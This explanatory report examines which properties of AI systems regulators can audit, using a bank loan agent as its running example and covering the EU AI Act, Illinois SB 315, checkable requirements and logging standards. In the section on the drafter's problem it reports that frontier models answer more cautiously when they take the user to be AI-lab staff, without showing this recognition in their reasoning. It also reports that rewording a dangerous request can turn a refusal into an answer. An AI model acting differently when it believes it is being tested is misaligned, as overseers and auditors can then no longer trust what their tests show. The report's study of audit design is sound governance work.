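# Which AI system properties regulators can audit: logs, interfaces and model internals

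## What an AI audit is and who may demand one

In an AI audit, someone independent of the people who built or run an AI system checks that system, or the company behind it, against stated requirements. The practice is modeled on financial auditing, in which outside accountants examine a company's books and vouch for them to investors. Governments have begun to write AI audits into law, but a rule does little if nobody can check whether a company has obeyed it, and some properties of AI systems are much harder for an outsider to check than others.

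*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against predefined standards. Independence separates an audit from a developer's own testing. AI companies test their models before release, and some have in-house teams that conduct "internal audits", but outsiders tend not to regard these as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. The predefined standard separates an audit from other useful research, such as an expert probing a chatbot and reporting something odd, because an auditor has to be able to conclude whether the company met a particular requirement.

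A company can publish a long safety report without being audited, since readers see only what its staff chose to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more would not fix this, because many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes that third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information verify the claims of companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models. An auditor can therefore examine a system that is entirely closed to the public, provided the company has kept documents, data and logs worth examining.

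### Four places to look

Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as databases, web browsers or code. A customer applies for €15,000. The agent reads the form, fetches the customer's file from a credit bureau, looks up past payments in the bank's own database, and then approves the loan, refuses it or passes the case to a loan officer. The agent runs on a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, which the bank rents from an AI company.

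Article 3 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A bank that buys the finished agent from a software firm is a deployer, while a bank that builds the agent itself is both provider and deployer. In both cases, the AI company is the provider of the underlying model. The evidence is therefore usually split between the bank, which has the loan files, and the AI company, which has the model.

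An auditor checking whether the agent treats applicants properly might begin with its logs, which are records of events that the system makes automatically as it runs. The auditor can learn from a log that the agent refused a given application at 10:42 without passing it to a loan officer. If the entries for one run link the request to the outcome, they form a trace, and the auditor can follow the case step by step. The interfaces are the points where the agent exchanges messages with the credit bureau, the database and the loan officer's queue. A schema, a fixed format for these messages, might require a reason code on every refusal, and a simple program can check every refusal for one.

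The model itself is harder to audit. It consists of weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and each time it runs it computes intermediate values called activations. Most of what makes the agent refuse one applicant and accept another is in these numbers, but no programmer wrote it down as a rule. The infrastructure is the software, hardware and sites that companies use to train, run and monitor the model. An inspector could check there whether the version the bank tested in spring is the one now making decisions, or whether an engineer can delete log entries.

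### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can learn about an AI system depends on which parts of it the company lets them access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts terms from software testing to describe this access.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. For the loan agent, the auditor could submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because queries yield concrete evidence about the specific system, let the auditor try cases that have not yet come up, and work whatever is inside the system. Casper and colleagues accept that querying is useful but find it very limiting. There are far too many possible applications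 to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't tell which part of the system caused a decision. If the agent refuses an applicant, the cause may be the model or a filter that the bank's programmers put in front of it.

White-box access lets an auditor read the model's weights and activations. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to check for dormant harmful abilities. Gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the input changed slightly, let the auditor search automatically for applications that make the agent fail instead of guessing at them. There are many levels of access between black-box and white-box. One of them, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, lets the auditor run any analysis on the model without being able to copy it, which partly addresses the companies'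 worry about theft.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as documentation, training data, code and the results of the company's own tests. If the bank trained its agent on twenty years of past loan decisions, an auditor with that data can check it directly for old prejudice. Outside-the-box access is no stronger or weaker than white-box access, and someone who has all the model's weights may still know nothing about the data used to train it.

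Papers define these terms differently. Casper and colleagues classify source code as outside-the-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code and the training procedure, but typically not the training data, as part of white-box access. A rule that grants an auditor only "white-box access" therefore invites a dispute about what the company has to hand over, so it is safer to list the items.

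### Who may demand an audit in the European Union

Until recently, outsiders could see AI developers' non-public information only by invitation. Brundage and colleagues write that this access depends on bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. Even under that arrangement, Anthropic would keep the right to redact some material, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). The AI Act, by contrast, gives regulators a legal power to demand evidence, and divides that power between national authorities and the European Commission.

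Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules. Under Article 74, the national authority that already supervises a bank is also the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI systems the bank uses in its financial services, unless the state names another. That authority can demand the provider's documentation and development data in full and, under narrower conditions, source code.

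The loan agent is high-risk under the Act because it assesses credit. The *National Law Review* (2026) names credit assessment among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, along with employment, education and law enforcement. The remaining high-risk systems are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Providers and deployers of Annex III systems were to take on their high-risk duties on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble explains that the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities, which meant that audits had no agreed standard and some countries had no authority to apply one.

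In the meantime, the bank's supervisor has little in the AI Act to audit the agent against, because the requirements on matters such as logging and human oversight do not apply for another year. The Act's bans on manipulative and other prohibited practices do apply, and since August 2026 an agent that chats with applicants has had to tell them they are dealing with AI. Data-protection law binds the bank regardless of the Act.

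A high-risk system already in service before the new date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches its agent in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design can keep using it without meeting the duties, and a vendor can keep selling units of the same type. Replacing the underlying model would presumably count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

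The Act also does not require an outside assessment before the loan agent serves its first customer. Under Article 43, providers assess their own compliance for every use in Annex III except biometrics, without a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess products. Hiring and education systems follow the same route, although Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as evaluating them. The Commission may extend outside assessment to them later. For now, the loan agent will be independently audited only if the supervisor asks for an audit or the bank voluntarily pays for one.

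General-purpose models have a different supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office, whose powers are already in force. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the Office could enforce the rules for providers of these models from 2 August 2026. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to fix the model, restrict it or take it off the market. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*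 (2026). Christoph doubts that the Office has enough staff, because the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small. He cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030.

The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, with exceptions set out in the enacted text (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An auditor tracing one bad decision by the loan agent could need the help of two authorities. If the bank builds the agent on a rented model, its financial supervisor oversees the agent and the AI Office oversees the model. If the AI company that made the model also sells the finished agent, the AI Office supervises that company for both, while the bank, as deployer, stays under national supervision. If the bank makes both the model and the agent, an exception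 for financial institutions keeps the agent under the financial supervisor.

### Who may demand one in the United States

The state laws in California and Illinois bind the developers of frontier models, but they do not give anyone the right to audit a bank's loan agent.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of their models, publish how they manage those risks, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to choose and disclose their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The law does not require developers to hire an auditor. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same template.

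Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require an independent third party to audit developers' compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, a small fraction of what the AI Office could impose.

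According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also has rules on the auditor's access and on how companies report, keep and publish the results. Much of what the Act requires of a developer, according to the same summary, is to write a safety framework and carry it out. This limits the audit, because the auditor will largely be checking whether the company follows its own document.

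States are still deciding who counts as an auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) reports that California has enacted two further measures, one to develop standards for independent verifiers and another to create a state registry and bar unregistered firms from selling AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

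### The drafter's problem

Even when a regulator can demand an audit, what the auditor can find may be limited. Suppose a regulator requires the loan agent to log every refusal with a time and a reason code, and also forbids it to discriminate. An auditor with the bank's application records can check the first rule in an afternoon, but the second is the one applicants care about, and it is much harder to check. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the tested cases without fixing the flaw.

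Newer models can make audits less reliable without any developer intending it. In August 2026 the research nonprofit Transluce reported that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they take the user to be, even when the task is the same. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work at AI labs. This undercuts the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reasonable in 2024, that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but that this is no longer visible in newer ones. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does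 not detect that it is being tested. Steinhardt objects that sampling real use catches problems only after they occur.

Sometimes the weakness in an audit is the requirement more than the evidence. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces the rules using criteria that providers still partly define. Her example is a test of dangerous capabilities in which OpenAI's model sometimes refused the task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, on the view that the model could have done the task. That choice is cautious and defensible, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking model. An auditor who checked only whether each company had followed its own method would pass them both.

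Better access helps with only some of this so far. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A regulator writing rules for the loan agent today must therefore choose between requirements that an auditor can confirm and requirements that come closer to what applicants need. The logging rule alone could leave applicants unfairly refused even if every decision were recorded correctly.

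## Writing a requirement that can be checked

An auditor can check the loan agent's logging rule in an afternoon because the rule settles in advance which events count and what each record must contain. A bare ban on discrimination leaves all of that to the auditor. To get from the one to the other, a drafter can put five tests to each draft requirement:

1. The drafter can write down what counts as passing.
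2. The auditor can see the evidence with the access the law gives.
3. Two auditors with the same evidence reach the same result.
4. A company would find it hard to meet the requirement while defeating its purpose.
5. Meeting the requirement reduces the harm that prompted it.

Writing a pass condition takes more work than it seems. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses the example of a firm that claims of its agent that "a person approves every external email". To make the claim checkable, Zhao specifies the policy, the emails and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The revised claim is that for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person had already approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. This is narrower than the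 original, since it excludes emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents at once.

Zhao allows three verdicts: contradicted, supported and undecidable. One unapproved email contradicts the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete. The evidence supports the claim only if it covers every email in the period and each one conforms. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. If an undecidable case carries no penalty, a company does better by losing a log than by keeping one that shows a breach, so the rule should make the missing record itself a breach.

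Auditors may also be unable to get evidence that exists. An auditor who has only the bank's files cannot check a requirement about the model's training data, because the AI company holds that data. Even an accessible log helps only if it contains the facts the auditor needs, and the AI Act does not yet specify these. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the Act leaves the content of logs to a technical standard, but the official request for that standard refers back to the Act.

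### Measuring whether auditors agree

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that "an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion" and that current accounts of a model's internal workings don't meet this standard. Much of the AI Act may not meet it either. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Marino, Hunter and colleagues had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems. Three people with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply with a given article) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The widest split was over a credit-scoring system's risk management, which one rater scored 1 and the other two scored 5. Some of the raters were students, and two of them leaned consistently in opposite directions. Without those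 two, alpha rises to 0.786.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 automated tools that help companies work out which of the Act's duties apply to them, and found that their results were inconsistent and could not be reproduced. The tools' reports often restated a legal duty instead of naming a document or control that would meet it.

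A regulator can test a draft rule before it takes effect by giving two auditors the same case files and comparing their findings. Researchers routinely make similar checks. For *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks can support EU compliance, at least two experts independently labelled about 120 of 597 test questions.

Suppose two auditors each judge 100 loan files. Both pass 70 and both fail 15. They disagree on the remaining 15, of which the first auditor alone passes 8 and the second alone passes 7. They agree on 85% of the files, which sounds reassuring, but they both pass most files, so they would often agree even if their judgements were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first auditor passes 78 files and the second passes 77. By chance, both would pass 0.78 × 0.77, or 60.1% of the files, and both would fail 0.22 × 0.23, or 5.1%. That makes 65.1% agreement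 by chance. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.85 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651) ≈ 0.57

The disagreement is concentrated among failed files, where it matters most. At least one auditor failed 30 of the files, but both failed only 15 of those. If one auditor fails a file, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the other would have passed it.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the auditors. If both auditors had passed the same 45 files and failed the same 40, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still agree on 85%, but kappa would be about 0.70. A regulator who sets a minimum kappa should therefore specify the mix of trial files and include plenty of borderline ones.

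A rule may not be useful even if auditors always agree on whether it was followed. If every refusal must carry a reason code, a bank could have the agent enter "other" each time. Auditors would agree that the bank had complied, but applicants would not learn why they were refused. The regulator could cap "other" at 5% of refusals, but the agent might then enter a plausible code that had nothing to do with the decision. Even an accurate code mainly helps applicants who can correct a mistake in their file, and does much less for someone refused because of where they live.

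### Deferring to a human when unsure

The wording of the rule "the agent must defer to a human when unsure" makes it impossible to audit. No record shows an agent being "unsure", and "defer" could mean anything from stopping work to adding a note to the file.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's duties into smaller checks, three of which bear on the rule. An auditor can confirm that a person can take over from the system, and that the system hands control to a person when it fails. The auditor can also test calibration, which is how well the system's confidence scores match its performance. If the system gives each of 1,000 decisions a score of 0.9, about 900 of them should be right. Of the three checks, only calibration tests how the system behaves. The paper's seven checks under human oversight all confirm that a safeguard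 or procedure is in place, and none measures how often a supervisor catches an error.

A first rewrite might require the agent to pass an application to a loan officer whenever its confidence score is below 0.90. Two auditors with the scores in front of them would agree on the result. However, a rented model may not report a score, and a bank could satisfy the rule by choosing a model that is nearly always confident. A fuller version, with figures chosen for illustration, deals with both:

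> The agent may not send a decision until a loan officer has recorded one if (a) the agent's confidence score is missing or below 0.90, (b) the credit bureau returned no file, or (c) the income on the form differs from the bank's own records by more than 20%. The bank's case system, which the agent cannot edit, must record the score, the results of checks (b) and (c), and the times of the agent's and the officer's decisions. Each quarter, loan officers who have not seen the agent's decisions must make their own decisions on a random sample of 300 applications that the agent handled alone. The bank fails if they disagree with the agent on more than 30 of these, and a missing record is a breach.

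This passes all five tests reasonably well. The evidence is in the bank's own systems, the quarterly review would reveal an overconfident model, and doubtful cases go to a person before the applicant gets an answer. The limit of 30 is a little crude, since a bank whose true rate of disagreement was exactly 10% would fail nearly half the time by chance.

But the rewritten requirement omits much of what the original covered. An applicant with an unusual history, such as income from three countries, may trigger none of the conditions if the agent is confident but wrong. Agreement with loan officers is also a poor measure of accuracy. If the officers share a prejudice, an agent that copies it will pass, and nobody learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

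The rule also doesn't guarantee that an officer thinks about the case. Zhao notes that a record of an approval doesn't show what the approver understood. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes current methods for flagging uncertain inputs as reasonable, but its list of problems that need more research includes people's tendency to over-rely on a system that usually works. A regulator who wants to preserve the broader protection could keep the original sentence as a general duty, for courts to interpret after something has gone wrong, and use the detailed version for routine audits.

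### Four kinds of property

The evidence a requirement needs depends on the kind of property it describes.

| Kind of property | Example for the loan agent | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about one event | This refusal carries a reason code | The record of that event |
| A relation between events | The officer's decision came before the letter to the applicant | A trace linking the two events, with reliable times and identifiers |
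| A rate over many cases | The agent refuses similar applicants from two districts equally often | All the cases or a random sample, with each applicant's district |
| A disposition: what the model would do in untried conditions | The agent would still treat the two districts alike in a recession | Experiments under conditions the auditor chooses, and a reason to think the results carry over |

The rewritten deferral rule specifies facts (the recorded score), a relation (the officer decides first) and a rate (disagreements per 300 cases). The rewriting could not preserve the disposition described in the original sentence, which covered any doubt the agent might have.

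Some regulators already ask for rates. New York City's hiring-audit law, for example, requires auditors to compare how often a tool selects applicants from different groups. Software can also track a rate continuously. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that observe a long sequence of decisions and update an estimate of the system's bias after each one, with error bounds. The estimate covers only the decisions observed so far, so it cannot establish how the system would treat applicants under new conditions, such as a recession.

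### Properties that take several runs to check

A single trace can prove a breach of some requirements but not others. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains the difference by treating a system as the set *T* of all the traces it can produce. A trace property *P* is a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if all its traces are in *P* (*T* ⊆ *P*). One of the paper's examples is a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. An auditor can prove a breach of this rule by finding one trace in which the system did so.

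A hyperproperty **H** is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of traces. A system with traces *T* satisfies **H** if *T* ∈ **H**. Whether one trace is acceptable can therefore depend on the others. For example, if the average response time across all runs must be under one second, a ten-second delay in one run is acceptable as long as the others are quick enough.

An auditor usually has to compare runs to tell whether secret information influenced an output. Suppose a lending agent can see applicants' card payments, including some to clinics, and a rule forbids it to let health affect its decisions. The trace of one run shows that the agent read the payments and refused the loan, but not whether the clinic payments affected the decision. To find out, the auditor needs a second run with the same application but without the clinic payments. If the agent always gives the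 same answer to the same input, different outcomes in the two runs prove a breach. If its answers vary by chance, as language models' answers often do, the auditor has to repeat both versions many times and compare the refusal rates. Matching results don't prove compliance, because the same test might give different results for another applicant.

The bank's ordinary logs will rarely contain the second run, because real customers differ in more than one respect. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) describes software that compares each new trace with stored ones, and notes that the memory and time this takes can grow with the number of traces. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a monitor that constructs some of the comparison traces itself. For the loan agent, this means running the agent again on an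 altered application. The rule on health would be largely unenforceable if the law gave the auditor the logs but no right to run the system.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for mortgages in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took 8,373 real applications that US lenders had refused, all from areas with large minority populations, and submitted each one twice to four small open models. The second version kept the applicant's own finances but replaced the area's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with a similar relative income. One Llama model refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic areas of New York, but 34.0% of the same applications with the mostly White area's figures. A Mistral model decided almost identically on both versions, but when it refused both, it tended to list more reasons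 for the minority-area version, which an audit of approval rates alone would have missed.

A real bank's system may not show gaps of this size, because the models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and the prompts stated the area's minority share, which a careful bank would leave out. But an auditor could use the same method on any agent that accepts test applications.

A drafter can sometimes avoid comparisons by substituting a stricter trace property. If the agent may not open any card payments before it decides, one trace is enough to prove a breach. But the bank then loses legitimate information about spending, and health may still affect the decision through other data the agent reads, such as a gap in employment.

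Updates are another reason to prefer trace properties where possible. If a bank updates its agent to do only some of the things it could do before, every trace property still holds, but a hyperproperty may not. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. Restricting the program to always output the secret bit adds no new behavior, but it gives the secret away. An auditor checking a hyperproperty would therefore have to repeat the comparisons even after an update that only removed features.

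### How many cases to sample

If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of cases, and the auditor draws *n* cases independently and at random, the chance that none of them shows the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the agent mishandles one application in 100, an auditor who samples 100 files has a 63% chance of finding a mishandled one, and needs 299 files for a 95% chance. Rarer faults need proportionally larger samples. If the fault affects one application in 1,000, 300 files give only a 26% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. At a bank that handles 40,000 applications a year, that fault would affect around 40 people, and an auditor who read 300 files would probably miss all of them.

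These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who spots only half of them needs about twice as many files. The formula also assumes random draws, so it does not apply if the bank picks the files. A fault that appears only in a recession will not show up in files from a good year, however many the auditor reads. Checking for missing reason codes does not require sampling, because a program can check every refusal.

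### Objections to regulating by audit

*Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* examines two checklists for governments buying AI, one from the World Economic Forum and the other from the Canadian government, to show how much experts can already check. Experts can measure how far the people who labelled the training data agreed with each other, and whether some groups are under-represented in it. Once someone has chosen a metric, monitoring a deployed system for changes is relatively easy. But experts mostly can't connect these measurements to results. Nobody can say what a given level of disagreement among labellers implies for the system's decisions or, in many settings, whether the mathematical goal a developer gave the system matches the policy goal.

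The article's answer is to design systems that others can regulate. This is more practical for loans than for most uses because much of the data in a loan application comes in tables, and developers already know how to build models for such data that people can read directly. A regulator could require such a model for the final decision and let lenders use the language model to read the forms.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that some proposed rules require things nobody knows how to do. For example, a rule might require an explanation for every prediction, but explanation methods struggle with the most advanced systems, experts disagree about which method to use, and the requirement could reduce accuracy. They also find no US agency well placed to audit AI, and consider it notoriously hard to ensure that private auditors are independent.

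A feasible rule can still fail to reduce the harm it targets, a problem that has been called regulatory mismatch. The example given is restricting language models to prevent bioweapons, when Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as the chatbots of 2023. Models have improved enormously since then, so that comparison is out of date, but it is still useful to ask of any draft rule how much the harm would fall if every company complied.

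Guha and colleagues also expect rules to become more contentious as they become more concrete, because a concrete rule forces a choice between values. To check whether the loan agent treats ethnic groups equally, an auditor needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity, which intrudes on their privacy. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, reports that considering race and gender in underwriting could have reduced a disparity in loan pricing, but US law does not permit it. Better drafting can't remove such conflicts, but the legislature can at least settle them in the text, for instance by stating how large a gap in refusal rates it will tolerate. Guha and colleagues warn against handing these choices to private bodies as if they were purely technical.

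Parts of their case have weakened since 2024. The EU's AI Office now has enforcement powers, and Illinois has legislated for annual audits, although neither has much of a record yet. There has also been some progress on audit criteria. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard rubric for assessing AI systems and how organisations build and run them. The researchers tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The rubric helped them find problems specific to each system. But they applied it themselves, so the trial is weak evidence that independent auditors would give the same scores.

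*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the use of benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It contrasts benchmarks with crash tests. Engineers have a theory of what causes damage in a crash, so they can infer that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed. No such theory exists for language models, so passing one set of questions doesn't guarantee that a model will pass another.

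Safety test results can change with the wording and formatting of the requests. One study used 160 dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse, and varied the wording and formatting of each in 20 ways without changing what it asked for. Safety scores varied by at least 5% between versions for most of the 11 models tested, and by as much as 20% for Mixtral 8x7B. Sometimes just switching between capitals and lower case turned a refusal into an answer.

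The models were fairly small, and another language model graded the answers, so some of the variation may come from the grader. A regulator could also require a minimum score on each of 20 wordings that the auditor picks after the company has submitted its model. That would make the test harder to game, but other wordings would remain untested, and I see no way for a benchmark alone to cover them all.

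The objection is much weaker against the other kinds of requirement. An auditor can establish that a refusal lacked a reason code, or estimate an error rate from a random sample of real cases, without a theory of the model. Stanovsky and colleagues similarly propose mandatory human oversight and audits of the system's real outputs for high-risk uses, and clear warnings to users for low-risk uses. However, an audit of real outputs finds a fault only after applicants have suffered from it. The proposal also relies on human reviewers staying attentive, which the paper treats as a matter for further research.

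Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* defends imperfect tests because finding some flaws reduces risk, even if others are missed. Apollo carries out such audits itself and concedes that they can create false confidence. The damage from false confidence depends largely on what a pass allows the company to do. A misleading benchmark score does applicants little harm if the bank must still send doubtful cases to loan officers and open its files to random checks, but if a pass lets the bank drop those safeguards, nothing else is in place to catch what the benchmark missed.

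## Deciding what a log must record

The rewritten deferral rule specifies what the bank's case system must record. The AI Act also requires logs, but for a loan agent it leaves their content almost entirely to the provider. A bank could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to show its supervisor what happened to a particular applicant.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, the logs must help detect risks and significant changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after it goes on sale, and let the deployer oversee its operation.

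All of these purposes concern the system as a whole. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* follows the cross-references in Article 12 and finds no requirement to record how a system's parts worked together on one occasion. A software firm could arguably comply by logging only how many applications its agent refused each week, how often it crashed and when its software changed. The firm must also explain in its technical documentation how the components fit together, but it writes that description before it sells the agent. The word "agent" doesn't appear in these provisions, and a model with five tools counts as a single AI system.

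The Act sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example from street cameras). Under Article 12(3), the log must record when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor can check for each of these items, but the Act has no such list for credit assessment.

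Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, while providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If the bank refuses an applicant in January and she complains in September, the record of her refusal may be gone, although the provider will still have the general description of the agent into the late 2030s. Banks may have to keep more, because the Act makes the logs part of the records they keep under financial-services law, but that law was not designed to record how an agent reached a decision.

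The retention duty covers only logs that the company controls. If the loan agent queries a credit bureau and runs on a model rented from an AI company, the bank, the bureau and the AI company may each hold part of the trace, and none of them is required to keep all of it.

Article 21(2) lets a competent authority obtain a high-risk system's logs from its provider by reasoned request, again only if the provider controls them. If the bank bought its agent and stores the logs itself, the provider may have nothing to hand over, and the supervisor would have to use its ordinary powers over the bank. Even a successful request yields only what the provider chose to record.

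For the loan agent, all of these duties begin on 2 December 2027, but some duties that depend on good records began earlier. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. That article entitles a person refused credit on the basis of a high-risk system's output to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Providers have also had to investigate the causes of serious incidents since that date. The Act therefore requires explanations and investigations sixteen months before it requires the logs that would support them. A bank might dispute even the duty to explain, because the Digital Omnibus also postponed the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk.

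### Who is supposed to fill the gap

Laws rarely contain technical detail, which may instead come from a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's *Official Journal*, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

However, the Commission's June 2025 request contains only two sentences on logging. In them, the Commission asks for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12", the article that lacks the detail. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* calls this delegation circular. The drafters used the same wording for several other subjects, so they did not single out logging.

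This argument shows that no binding text specifies what a bank must log, but the standard could still do so. Standards committees often write more than their instructions require, and the paper accepts that a detailed standard would weaken its case. The German standards body DIN (2026) sells an English version of the draft from €90.50, and the opening pages are free online, so the paper is too pessimistic in treating the draft as unavailable to the public.

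CEN's *prEN 18229-1* is the draft European standard on logging. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, opened it for comment from 28 May to 20 August 2026 and forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. That is three months after the Commission's request is due to expire and about six months before the loan agent's duties begin. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission checks each published standard against the Act before citing it, so this review would also have to fit into those six months. The first standard to complete this process covers quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported its citation in October 2026.

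The timetable leaves little room for improving the draft. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a successful comment period and holds the comments over for the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, a supervisor who asked for more detail in summer 2026 will have to wait for the second edition. The process is also hard to follow from outside. In November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

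### What the draft standards contain

The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For the loan agent, the logs must show that the bank was running the right software and using it for loans. These facts are useful, but the supervisor cannot learn from them how the agent handled a particular applicant.

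CEN's draft also lets the provider decide how much traceability is appropriate. A table links this decision to the kind of harm that might occur. For irreversible harm, for example, the provider must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed, which could take far longer than six months. The draft counts economic interference with someone's rights as a harm, so a wrongful refusal might qualify, but the provider decides whether it does.

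The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to happen. A system could therefore log that an application should have gone to a loan officer and did not. The draft's examples of events include sensor readings, processor load and changes in accuracy, which would suit a factory machine better than an agent that reads files and decides on loans. DIN's contents list includes a table of events to log, so the finished standard will probably name at least some events.

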